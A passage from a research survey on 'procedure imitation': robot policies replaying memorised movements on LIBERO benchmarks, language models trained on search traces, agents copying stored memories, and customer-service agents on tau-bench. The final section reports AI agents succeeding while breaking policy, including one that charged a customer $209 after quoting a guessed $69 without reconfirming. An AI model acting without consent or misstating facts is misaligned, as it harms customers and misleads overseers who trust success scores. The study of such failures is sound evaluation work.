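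Those scores show less than they seem to because the robots are tested on the same tasks they were trained on, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. The instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are the same, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A robot that had memorised one movement for each task and could correct it slightly would score very well.

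### Changing the test

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, $\pi_{0.5}$ and its predecessor $\pi_0$, all of which had scored above 90% on the ordinary test. They changed one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. When objects changed places, the success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero, while $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded 38% of the time on Goal.

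A robot had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. In some runs, the researchers removed the bottle, and the robot still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. In others, they put a can of alphabet soup there, and it took the soup. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx".

LIBERO-PRO's near-zero scores for changed tasks are less reliable, because the released code had a fault. Chen and colleagues explain that the code gave the robot the old instruction and then checked whether it had done the new task, so a robot that followed its instruction would have failed. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) could not establish which published scores the fault affected. It cites a re-evaluation in which $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 26% on changed tasks once it received the new instructions, compared with 1% on the public leaderboard. The fault doesn't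 affect the scores for moved objects, because the instruction stays the same.

LIBERO-Plus, which appeared in the same month, changes the original tests in seven ways. $\pi_0$ succeeded in 94.2% of the original tests and in 79.6% under different lighting, but in only 15.8% from a new camera position and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. A network trained on images of a table from only one angle may misjudge where things are from another, so these failures need not come from memorised movements.

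The tests that changed the request are better evidence. Fei and colleagues first removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on Object, and its success rate fell substantially only on Long. When they then named a different object in the same scene, the success rate dropped almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the robot carried out the original task, for example putting the alphabet soup in the basket when asked for the butter.

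LIBERO-Plus concludes that the models tend to ignore language. This fits the Object suite, where the arrangement of the groceries already identifies the task and the robot doesn't need the instruction. It fits the Goal suite less well, because all ten tasks share a scene. On LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time on Object but only 53.2% on Goal, so the wording clearly affected what it did.

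### When the right movement changes

Chen and colleagues separate changes that leave the demonstrated movement correct, such as rewording the instruction or recolouring the bowl, from changes that require a different movement, such as swapping the positions of two objects or asking for a different object. They tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-PRO with the fault corrected, using 500 attempts for each figure.

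| Suite | Original | Reworded | New appearance | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 did even worse after swaps, with a success rate of at most 2.2% on any suite. The new tasks were achievable. A simple program that knew every object's exact position completed 90 of 100 attempts at the Object suite's new tasks, while $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 11%.

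OpenVLA scored zero on LIBERO-PRO whenever objects changed places or the task changed. Averaging the columns hides most of this, since its overall score is still 52%, as Singh and Kanjilal note.

Success rates also do not show what the robot did when it failed. Chen and colleagues therefore ran 381 more tests of $\pi_{0.5}$ with specific changes to the scene or the instruction, and a person labelled each recording.

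| What the robot did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated the original task | 52% |
| Did another demonstrated task | 15% |
| Combined parts of demonstrated tasks | 1% |
| Did what the change required, or nearly | 27% |
| Made no coherent movement | 4% |

A second person labelled 117 of the recordings and agreed 91% of the time on whether the robot had followed a familiar movement. The percentages depend on which tests the researchers chose. In 90 runs, they only shifted the object by 10 centimetres or reworded the description of its location, so the familiar movement could still succeed. Excluding those runs raises the share of familiar movements from 69% to 87%.

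The 4% is as informative as the 52%. The robots mostly completed a recognisable task, but not the requested one, whereas a policy that was merely confused by an unfamiliar request would fumble.

### Tracking the wrong object

In the tests on Object, the robot still used its cameras to some extent. When the researchers moved the requested item 10 centimetres, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped it with another item, the arm usually went to the old position and picked up the other item.

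They then combined the two changes, keeping the instruction the same but placing the wrong item 10 centimetres from the requested item's usual position. In all nine runs, the arm moved smoothly to the wrong item and picked it up. A robot replaying a fixed path would have reached for the old coordinates, so this one was adjusting its movement correctly, but to the wrong item.

The adjustment works only over short distances. When Singh and Kanjilal moved the requested item 7 centimetres in one direction, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 91% of attempts. Its success rate fell to 60% at 14 centimetres, 11% at 28 and zero at 35.

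The nine runs cannot show whether the instruction affected what the robot did, because the instruction never changed. In the tests on Goal, a changed instruction led the robot to do a different demonstrated task in 44 of 120 runs, including 21 of the 30 in which several parts of the instruction had changed. The scene was the same for every task, so the changed words must have caused the switch, even though the task it switched to did not match the request.

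Chen and colleagues also changed the network's internal state. In $\pi_{0.5}$, one part of the network processes the pictures and the instruction, and another uses the result to generate movements. They replaced that result with one saved from a different task. The hand ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 runs without the replacement. Changing this internal state can therefore redirect the arm, but the robot never completed the other task, probably because the saved result also contained an old view of the scene that never updated.

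Outside the Goal suite, there is weaker evidence that the instruction determines which task the robot performs. When the researchers named a new destination in the Spatial suite, the robot used the old one in all 30 runs. It might have matched the new sentence to the most similar one it knew, or recognised the scene and done what it always did there. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) also attributes this behaviour to shortcuts from the instruction, while earlier work by Fang and colleagues attributes it to shortcuts from vision. Both may be right, since in three of the four suites either the instruction or the scene is enough to identify the task.

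### Why a lookup fits the demonstrations

The demonstrations can fit two rules equally well. Suppose that in all 50 demonstrations of "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl is about 20 centimetres to the robot's left. A policy that always responds to that instruction by reaching 20 centimetres left then fits the data as well as one that locates the bowl in the image.

Chen and colleagues make the same point for flow matching. Let $s$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction, $k(\ell)$ the demonstrated instruction most similar to it, and $d = a - a_0$ the direction that the network must predict. The lowest average loss comes from predicting the average of $d$, given everything the network receives. If each instruction always came with nearly the same movement, knowing the instruction is almost as good as knowing the scene as well:

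$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid s,\ell,a_t,t] \approx \mathbb{E}[d \mid k(\ell),a_t,t].$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on the scene, so a network can achieve a low loss by looking up the instruction and ignoring the scene.

Small variations in the bowl's position may explain why the policy tracks it. If the position varies by a centimetre between demonstrations, a policy that always reaches exactly 20 centimetres left makes small errors, which it can reduce by learning small visual corrections. No demonstration has the bowl on the right, so training doesn't penalize a policy that would still reach left in that case.

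This argument shows that a lookup is possible, but the network might still learn to find the bowl. More demonstrations of the same kind will not push it to do so. Chen and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on a quarter, half and all of the original LIBERO demonstrations. With more demonstrations, success after objects were swapped barely changed on three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on Object. Every score for swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 points below the score on the original test.

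Rewarding the outcome did not help either. The researchers took a model trained on all the demonstrations and trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the usual tasks in the usual scenes. Success in training rose from about 80% to 88%, but every score for swapped objects and new tasks changed by at most four points. In the usual scenes, the model can earn the reward either by following the request or by repeating the old movement, so the reward favors following the request only if training includes scenes where the old movement fails.

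### The same words with different movements

The obvious remedy is to demonstrate the same instruction in scenes that require different movements. Chen and colleagues made such demonstrations in simulation by mirroring a scene, mirroring the path of the hand, and having a controller follow the new path. They kept only the attempts that completed the task. They also changed the training procedure so that each demonstration and its counterpart contributed to the same update, with a loss of

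$$L(s,\ell,a) + L(s',\ell,a'),$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the new scene and movement. The instruction $\ell$ is the same in both terms, so it cannot tell the network which movement to make.

Average success after swaps rose from 36% to 59%, although none of the added scenes had the same layout as a test scene. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations. Pairing them added two to five points on three suites and nothing on Object. Success on new tasks rose less, from 21% to 28%.

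The team also tested this on a real robot arm, which had to put one of four objects in a box. Every version got 400 demonstrations. One version got 100 per object in a single layout, and the others got 25 per object in each of four layouts.

| Training | Original positions | New positions | Two cans swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40/40 | 3/40 | 4/20 |
| Four layouts | 37/40 | 30/40 | 12/14 |
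| Four layouts, paired | 37/40 | 35/40 | 20/20 |

For the swapped-can test, the researchers retrained the four-layout versions without the layout that matched it. The first row shows how little the ordinary test reveals, since the robot had a perfect score until someone moved the objects.

One early attempt at a remedy, mirroring the Object scenes front to back, cut success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required different movements, but their main landmarks appeared in much the same parts of the camera picture. The robot could therefore no longer rely on the instruction and had little else to indicate which movement to make. When the researchers mirrored the scenes left to right, which visibly moved the landmarks, success on the original tasks stayed at 93%.

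Even then, success after swaps was only 1% in that trial, so a visible difference is not enough. The large gains on Object came later, when the team combined several kinds of changed scene and trained on all four suites together.

The robot's learning also depended closely on what had varied in training. When the instruction named a new destination on Spatial, the robot completed the old placement in 29 of 30 runs before the extra training and in only 3 afterwards. When the instruction named a new object, it still usually picked up the bowl. Every Spatial demonstration had involved the bowl, so the robot could learn them without using the object's name. Across all 381 tests, it still followed a familiar movement 47% of the time.

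Some existing data contain the necessary variety. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, has demonstrations of the same instructions in scenes where the drawers and switches are in different places. Pairing those demonstrations, without adding any new ones, raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, though each version was trained only once.

### Lifting an empty gripper

A robot can also base its next movement on its last one. In successful pick-up demonstrations, the gripper closes and then the arm lifts. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot to put a named object in a named container, then set up 50 trials in which the gripper closed on nothing. The arm lifted anyway in 82% of them. In other trials, an object near the wrist camera drew the robot away from the requested object 68% of the time.

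Doubling the number of demonstrations raised ordinary success from 42% to 48%, but the two failure rates fell by only two points each. The researchers then changed the data in three ways. They inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the hand's path so that the recorded movement was still correct. They wrote more specific descriptions of each movement. They also added pieces of random and failed attempts, labelled with what the arm had actually done. A failed attempt to pick up a bowl, for example, might supply an example of moving an empty gripper to the left and opening it.

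With all three changes, ordinary success rose to 84%. The arm lifted after an empty grasp in 24% of trials and chose the distracting object in 20%. After a successful grasp, it still lifted the object in 92% of trials, compared with 94% before.

A robot can also resist distraction by not looking. When the researchers removed the wrist camera, the robot chose the distracting object in only 12% of trials, but it found the requested one in just 48%, down from 88%. Their score for a policy therefore combines two measurements. $R$ is how much the predicted movement changes after an edit that should make no difference, and $S$ is the share of the necessary change that the policy makes after an edit that should. The score is

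$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores an input has $R=0$ and $S=0$, so it scores 0. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding such failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

### Heavier cartons, same lift

Sometimes a robot handles the right object but should move it differently. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made containers in LIBERO heavier and gave six models a clue that the weight had changed. In one test, the instruction mentioned a "full carton of milk", and the carton weighed 309 grams instead of 32. In others, coffee or soup was visible in an open mug or bowl.

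People lift heavier things more slowly. Xu tested whether the robots did too by comparing the ten commands that followed each grasp. For most models, the commands for full containers differed from those for ordinary containers no more than commands differed between repeated attempts with the same container.

The exceptions did not respond to weight either. The model SmolVLA lifted the carton more slowly when the instruction described it as "full", but also when the instruction described it as "empty" or just as a "carton of milk". Two other models lifted faster when the contents were visible. Visible contents also lowered the success rates of all six models, from 90% to 77% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

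This is weaker evidence of procedure imitation than fetching the wrong groceries, because the old lift often still worked. LIBERO also gives every object the same low density, so a robot couldn't learn from its demonstrations to lift a heavy carton differently. Xu suspects that demonstrations in general have this problem, because they record successful movements and one way of lifting may work for many objects.

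### Feeding a policy false positions

RageVLA is a small model that Singh and Kanjilal designed to prevent replay. They generated about 133,000 new demonstrations by randomly moving and rotating the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations, so that hardly any kept the original layout. One part of the model detects the objects and lists their positions. Another part chooses the movements, using this list and summaries of the camera pictures and the instruction.

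To test whether RageVLA was replaying memorised paths, the researchers gave each detected object the position of the next one on the list, using LIBERO's original Object layouts and leaving the camera images unchanged. A policy replaying a memorised path would still have succeeded in these layouts. RageVLA's success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so its movements depended on the positions it received.

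Removing the list altogether had no effect on success in those layouts. The policy can evidently work without it in a familiar scene, either by using the pictures or by relying on the objects' usual positions. When the objects were swapped, removing the list reduced success from 96.5% to 69%, so the pictures must supply much of the same information.

### The best current systems

The table gives average success over the four LIBERO-PRO suites. Separate teams ran the tests, but both gave the robot the correct new instruction.

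| System | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, as released | 27% | 26% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with Chen and colleagues' paired demonstrations | 59% | 28% |
| RageVLA, smaller version | 59% | 52% |
| RageVLA, larger version | 60% | 51% |

RageVLA's lead on new tasks comes largely from LIBERO's Object suite, where it scores 96%. On the Goal suite, where the robot cannot identify the task from the scene, the smaller version of RageVLA scores 20%, about the same as the released $\pi_{0.5}$. RageVLA recognises only LIBERO's objects, and Singh and Kanjilal have not tested it on a real robot.

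The highest scores come from *ASPIRE* (2026), in which a language model writes a program for each task, tries it on practice layouts and corrects it, rather than copying movements. Its average score across moved objects and changed tasks was 77 points higher than that of the strongest system it was compared with on Object, and more than 40 points higher on Spatial and Goal. Singh and Kanjilal report that it comes close to full success with its best language model. ASPIRE receives depth measurements and object outlines that RageVLA does not. On Goal, the most successful language models needed about an hour and $12 to $18 to prepare each task.

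## Language models that copy the record of a solution

A robot trained to copy movements isn't given the demonstrator's reasons for them, which may be why it repeats the same movements after the objects have moved. But some demonstrators, especially computer programs, leave a record of how they chose each action. Training on that record might teach a policy to work out the action for itself, or only to write text that looks like reasoning.

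### Copying a search

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, found that it can do the first. Procedure cloning adds the expert's intermediate results, $x_0, \dots, x_L$, to the loss used in behaviour cloning. With *s* for the situation and *a* for the expert's action, it minimises

$$-\log p(a \mid x, s) - \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \log p(x_\ell \mid x_{<\ell}, s).$$

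The policy has to predict each result from the ones before it, and only then the action.

In the maze task, the expert is a breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the agent one step at a time. Suppose the agent can go up or left, left is a dead end, and the goal is one cell up and two to the right. In the first snapshot, the search has marked the cells above and to the left of the agent with the moves that reach them, "up" and "left". The second snapshot adds the next cell on the upper route, and the third reaches the goal. The search then works back from the goal, marking the cells on the route, until it marks the agent's own cell with the move "up".

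Yang and colleagues trained an image-processing network to turn each snapshot of a maze search into the next. Given a new maze, the network generates the snapshots itself, without running a search program, until the agent's cell has a mark. The agent then makes the move the mark indicates.

The policies trained on 5 to 40 mazes and were tested on ten new ones. In mazes of 32 by 32 cells, ordinary cloning never reached the goal, although it solved nearly all of its training mazes. Procedure cloning had a 100% success rate. A third policy learned to predict the snapshots as a side task but chose its action directly from the map. This helped in smaller mazes but not in the large ones, so having the record in the training data was not enough by itself.

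It seems important that the network can get the move only from the last snapshot. If the snapshots are wrong, the move will usually be wrong too. The maze result is therefore good evidence that the network learned something that works like a search, at least for mazes of this kind.

The gain was smaller when two simulated robot arms had to sweep particles into bowls. Procedure cloning got 83.9% of the particles in, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. The "procedure" here was a single location, either the centre of the pile or a bowl, which the policy predicted before choosing its movement. *Thought Cloning* (2023) reports a similar advantage for agents that learned from a demonstrator's written thoughts as well as its actions.

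### Records from the wrong maze

A language model has another way to reach the answer, because it can look back at the problem as well as at its own working. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of the working matters. They trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with records from a search method called A*. At each step, A* examines the cell with the lowest value of

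$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell *n* and $h(n)$ is the distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell 5 steps from the start and 7 from the goal has a value of 12. The record has an entry each time the search adds a cell to its list or finishes with one, so a program can check whether a model's record is a legitimate run of A*.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on only the solutions and another on the correct search record followed by the solution. For a third, they swapped the records, so that each maze came with another maze's search record, followed by its own correct solution. They later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, in the same three ways on 50,000 mazes. The table shows how many test mazes each model solved.

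| Model and test mazes | Solutions only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same kind as training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| From scratch, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| From scratch, caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, same kind as training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

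The small model trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record. It typically began by examining a wall or a cell that was not the start, and then gave a correct route. When the training mazes had scattered walls instead of corridors, the model trained on swapped records scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct ones. The advantage held in a second run with different starting weights.

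If a record has nothing to do with the maze, its content can't help predict the route, so training favours a model that ignores the content and solves the maze from the map. Yang and colleagues' network could not have done this. It is unclear why the model trained on irrelevant records did so much better than the one trained on solutions alone, which had the same maps. Perhaps writing thousands of extra tokens lets a network do more computation, whatever the tokens mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that these tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that their meaning as English may be a poor guide to it. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the tokens work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, but both ideas are still conjectures.

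The Qwen3-8B results in the table seem to differ from the others, although Valmeekam and colleagues consider them largely consistent. Swapped records gave that model no real gain over solutions alone, while correct records raised its success in long corridors by 21 points. As they point out, mazes may have been in its pretraining data, so it may have needed to learn only the format. Irrelevant records may therefore help only small models that have to learn everything from one dataset.

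Training on correct records did not fully teach the model to search either. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. A model that had learned A* itself should have handled slightly longer searches. Among its correct solutions, the share with a valid record fell from 87.9% to 51.8%.

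Further training with an outcome reward improved the solutions but not always the records. For the model trained on correct records of mazes with scattered walls, the success rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the route, so it did not penalize invalid records.

### Arithmetic with another problem's working

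The benefit of irrelevant records did not carry over to arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, trained small models on artificial word problems. A typical problem is to work out how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees there and some facts about their organs. A program can check every step against the quantities that each calculation should use. Training problems needed up to 15 operations.

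| Working in the training data | All problems up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, because of how the problems handle large numbers. The model trained on swapped working was therefore close to useless on long problems. Its high average comes from short problems, which it could solve without any working. At every level in the table it did slightly worse than the model that wrote no working, so extra tokens alone did not help here.

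The scrambled row shows that working can fail the check and still be useful. The program rejects every record that opens with a jumbled block, even if the remaining sentences are sound, yet accuracy at 15 operations was three times as high with these records as with no working. Some of the invalid records in the maze experiments may also have been mostly right.

Even the model trained on correct working did not always follow a valid method on unfamiliar problems. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid working. In about half of these cases, the form and arithmetic were correct but a step used the wrong quantity, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

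Puduppully and colleagues also tried a version of the changed-situation test. In training, the question was always about the last quantity in a chain of calculations, so a model could learn to calculate to the end of the chain without reading the question. For the test, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. Among correct solutions to problems with about 20 operations, the share with an unnecessary calculation rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems had more irrelevant facts. Nearly all of these calculations led towards the quantity originally asked about. This is a mild form of procedure imitation, since the model usually stopped where it should.

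### What worked solutions teach a capable model

Large language models can already do a good deal of mathematics before anyone shows them worked solutions. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what such a model learns from these solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions written by another model and on versions damaged in various ways, then averaged the results over four mathematics tests.

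| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Correct, with 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits random | 2.7% |
| Correct, with the steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and the content of its steps has little effect. The first claim is well supported. After training on shuffled steps, the model opened over 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It had learned the phrases people use when checking their work, but its score was no better than before training.

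The row with all digits random shows that the second half goes too far. A solution that ends in a wrong answer can also contain many sound steps, and the untrained model already scored 84.8% on the easiest of the four tests. It probably had little arithmetic to learn and was picking up a habit of checking results and trying alternatives. The experiment does not show that a model could learn mathematics from wrong solutions. Training on steps taken from other problems, which is the closest match to Valmeekam and colleagues' swapped records, left the model worse than it started.

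Matching a model's usual way of writing may also matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong answers could be better training material than correct solutions written by people. It attributed this partly to the model-written solutions being closer to what the trained model would have written.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, separated the layout of a solution from its method. They inserted realistic mistakes into solutions to school word problems and carried each mistake through the later steps. A one-billion-parameter model trained on correct solutions solved 43.6% of test problems in at least one of two attempts. Models trained only on corrupt solutions averaged 13.8%. The researchers then trained each model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and accuracy reached about 60% regardless of how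 corrupt the earlier training solutions were.

Without any worked solutions first, the same reinforcement learning reached only 35.0%. With eight three-line examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, it reached 69.3%. The examples can't have taught the model to add, so they must have helped by showing it how to lay out an answer, and the model learned the arithmetic from the outcome reward. This is one small model on one kind of problem, but it fits the other results, in which a model can learn the form of a solution by copying but needs something that depends on the answer to learn the method.

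An outcome reward helped Chen and colleagues' robot arm much less, probably because the old movement earned the reward in the arm's usual scenes, whereas no single memorised solution can earn it across thousands of different word problems.

### Looking up how a similar task went

An agent can also copy a record without training, by looking it up while it works. Many agents save their past tasks, find the ones most like the new task, and add them to the prompt as examples. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026), stored reasoning raised one model's score on a test from 53.3% to 73.3%, and rewriting the records in a cleaner form raised it to 83.3%.

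But a similar problem may need a different method. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that had to make a number divisible by 22 from the digits 1 to 8. The example in its prompt used the same digits to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and split the digits into groups that each added up to about 18. The model copied this step and claimed that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18. That is true if the number uses each digit once, but the model took it from the example instead of deriving it from the divisibility rule.

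Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this kind of copying in three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled one stored in the agent's memory, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with it.

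That correlation alone proves little because similar tasks often have similar answers. Xiong and colleagues therefore ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its own stored outputs with the correct ones. Performance improved at once, so errors in the records had been causing errors in the new plans. When the agent saved everything it did, the gap between the two versions widened over time, because each new mistake became an example for later tasks.

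They compared several rules for which records to keep.

| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the initial records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add tasks a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, and delete records it judges unhelpful | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Add tasks that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
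| The same, and delete records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

All three agents did worse when they saved every record than when they saved none, though the third did only slightly worse. One rule deleted records that the agent had consulted several times with poor results on average. Many of these records described tasks that looked similar to the new one but needed a different output, so a correct record can still be a bad example. With a second rule that also deleted rarely used records, the hospital agent kept its accuracy with 248 records instead of 784.

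The results in the last two rows depend on the right answers, which Xiong and colleagues used in place of a human checker. A working agent would need a person to check each task. When a language model judged instead, deleting records made two of the agents worse, probably because it removed good records along with the bad.

### Stored workflows and skills

Newer agents often rewrite past runs as skills, short guides to what to do and what to check. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned the same sets of five past runs into either skills or workflow records, which keep more of the original steps. Agents succeeded 6.06 percentage points more often with skills than with workflow records. On one set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59% of the time with no record, 45% with a workflow record of five successful runs, and 75% with a skill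 made from those runs. So a record of successful runs can lower an agent's success rate when it includes every detour. On a second set of command-line tasks, though, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did better with workflow records than with skills.

In all six combinations of model and test, agents succeeded less often with skills made only from failed runs than with no record. Jiang and colleagues also report that skills fail when they rest on brittle assumptions or when the agent follows them without adapting them.

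*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found the same rigidity in coding agents that failed tasks with stored records but solved them without. Some stuck to a familiar workflow that broke the new task's requirements, and others relied on a remembered way of checking their work that gave them false confidence.

The clearest case of procedure imitation comes from *STRATA* (2026). In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, an agent with a memory system called Hermes was given a task about finding living things. The memory supplied a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it word for word. It scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another, while an agent with no memory solved the task. *STRATA* links procedures that have opposite goals, so that retrieving one also retrieves a warning and the procedure for the right goal. This raised the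 average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7, although the agent still has to heed the warning.

Agents make the same mistake with notes they wrote minutes earlier. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows agents that write scripts to play unfamiliar games. In one game, the control that brings two markers together reverses between the fourth and fifth levels and again before the sixth. All three runs with the model Opus 5 started the fifth level with the old direction. One run corrected the direction in its script but kept the new value for the sixth level, where it was wrong, and had to change it back. The other two rewrote their scripts to require the direction as an input each time, so they could reuse the procedure without assuming the old direction.

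A record corrected after a failure may still contain parts that don't apply to the next case. *After the Fix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs a mistake for one customer and then serves another. The obligation it learned about may still hold, but the agent needs to check whether the choice it made for the first customer suits the second. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that outside a few lines of work, almost no system retests a stored procedure when reusing it.

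## Customer-service agents given written procedures

An agent can ignore the record of a past task when it doesn't fit the current one, but a company that writes a procedure usually wants its agents to follow it. An airline's refund rules, for example, both describe how to serve customers and limit what the agent may do for them.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents on customer service. The agent receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing a company's database. It then talks to a customer played by another language model, which has private instructions about the customer's identity and goals. The airline version has 50 tasks and a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The retail version has 115 tasks about orders, returns and exchanges.

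When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The comparison works because Yao and colleagues refined each customer's instructions until the policy allowed only one correct final state, however the conversation went.

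A company also needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore run each task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and estimate the chance that *k* attempts would all succeed:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

A task with three successes in four attempts contributes 0.75 to the score for succeeding in a single attempt, 0.5 to the score for succeeding in both of two attempts, and 0 to the score for succeeding in all four. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its score for succeeding in all of eight attempts was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, that score would have been 2%, so the agent must have handled some tasks reliably and others badly.

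### A request to change a flight

In one example, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, booked 21 hours earlier. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent explains this and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The customer decides just to cancel, and the agent does so.

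If the agent had cancelled the ticket without waiting for an answer, the database would have ended up the same, and the agent would have received full marks for an action the customer had not agreed to. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap with the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's confirmation.

Suppose the agent had correctly said that it could not change a basic economy ticket, and done nothing more. It would have broken no rule and said nothing false, but the customer would still have had a ticket to the wrong city. The program would detect this failure because the ticket should have been cancelled. But when the correct final state is an unchanged database, an agent can get full marks without doing anything useful.

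### Successes that hide a violation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often τ-bench gives full marks to agents that broke the rules. They gave three models from 2025 four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then judged from the transcripts whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, and whether the agent described the policy correctly, described the data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's stated wishes, and answered every question. They counted a success as compliant only if it passed all six checks.

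| Model and tasks | Success | Compliant success | Success in all four attempts | Compliant success in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

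Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes included at least one violation. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had more successes than Kimi-K2-Thinking but fewer compliant ones, so a company choosing between them by success rate might have picked the wrong model.

In one conversation, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that upgrading to economy would cost $69, and the customer agreed to pay that amount from a gift card. But the agent had guessed the new fare instead of looking it up, and the upgrade cost $209. The agent made the upgrade without asking the customer again. The database showed the right cabin and payment method, so the agent received full marks.

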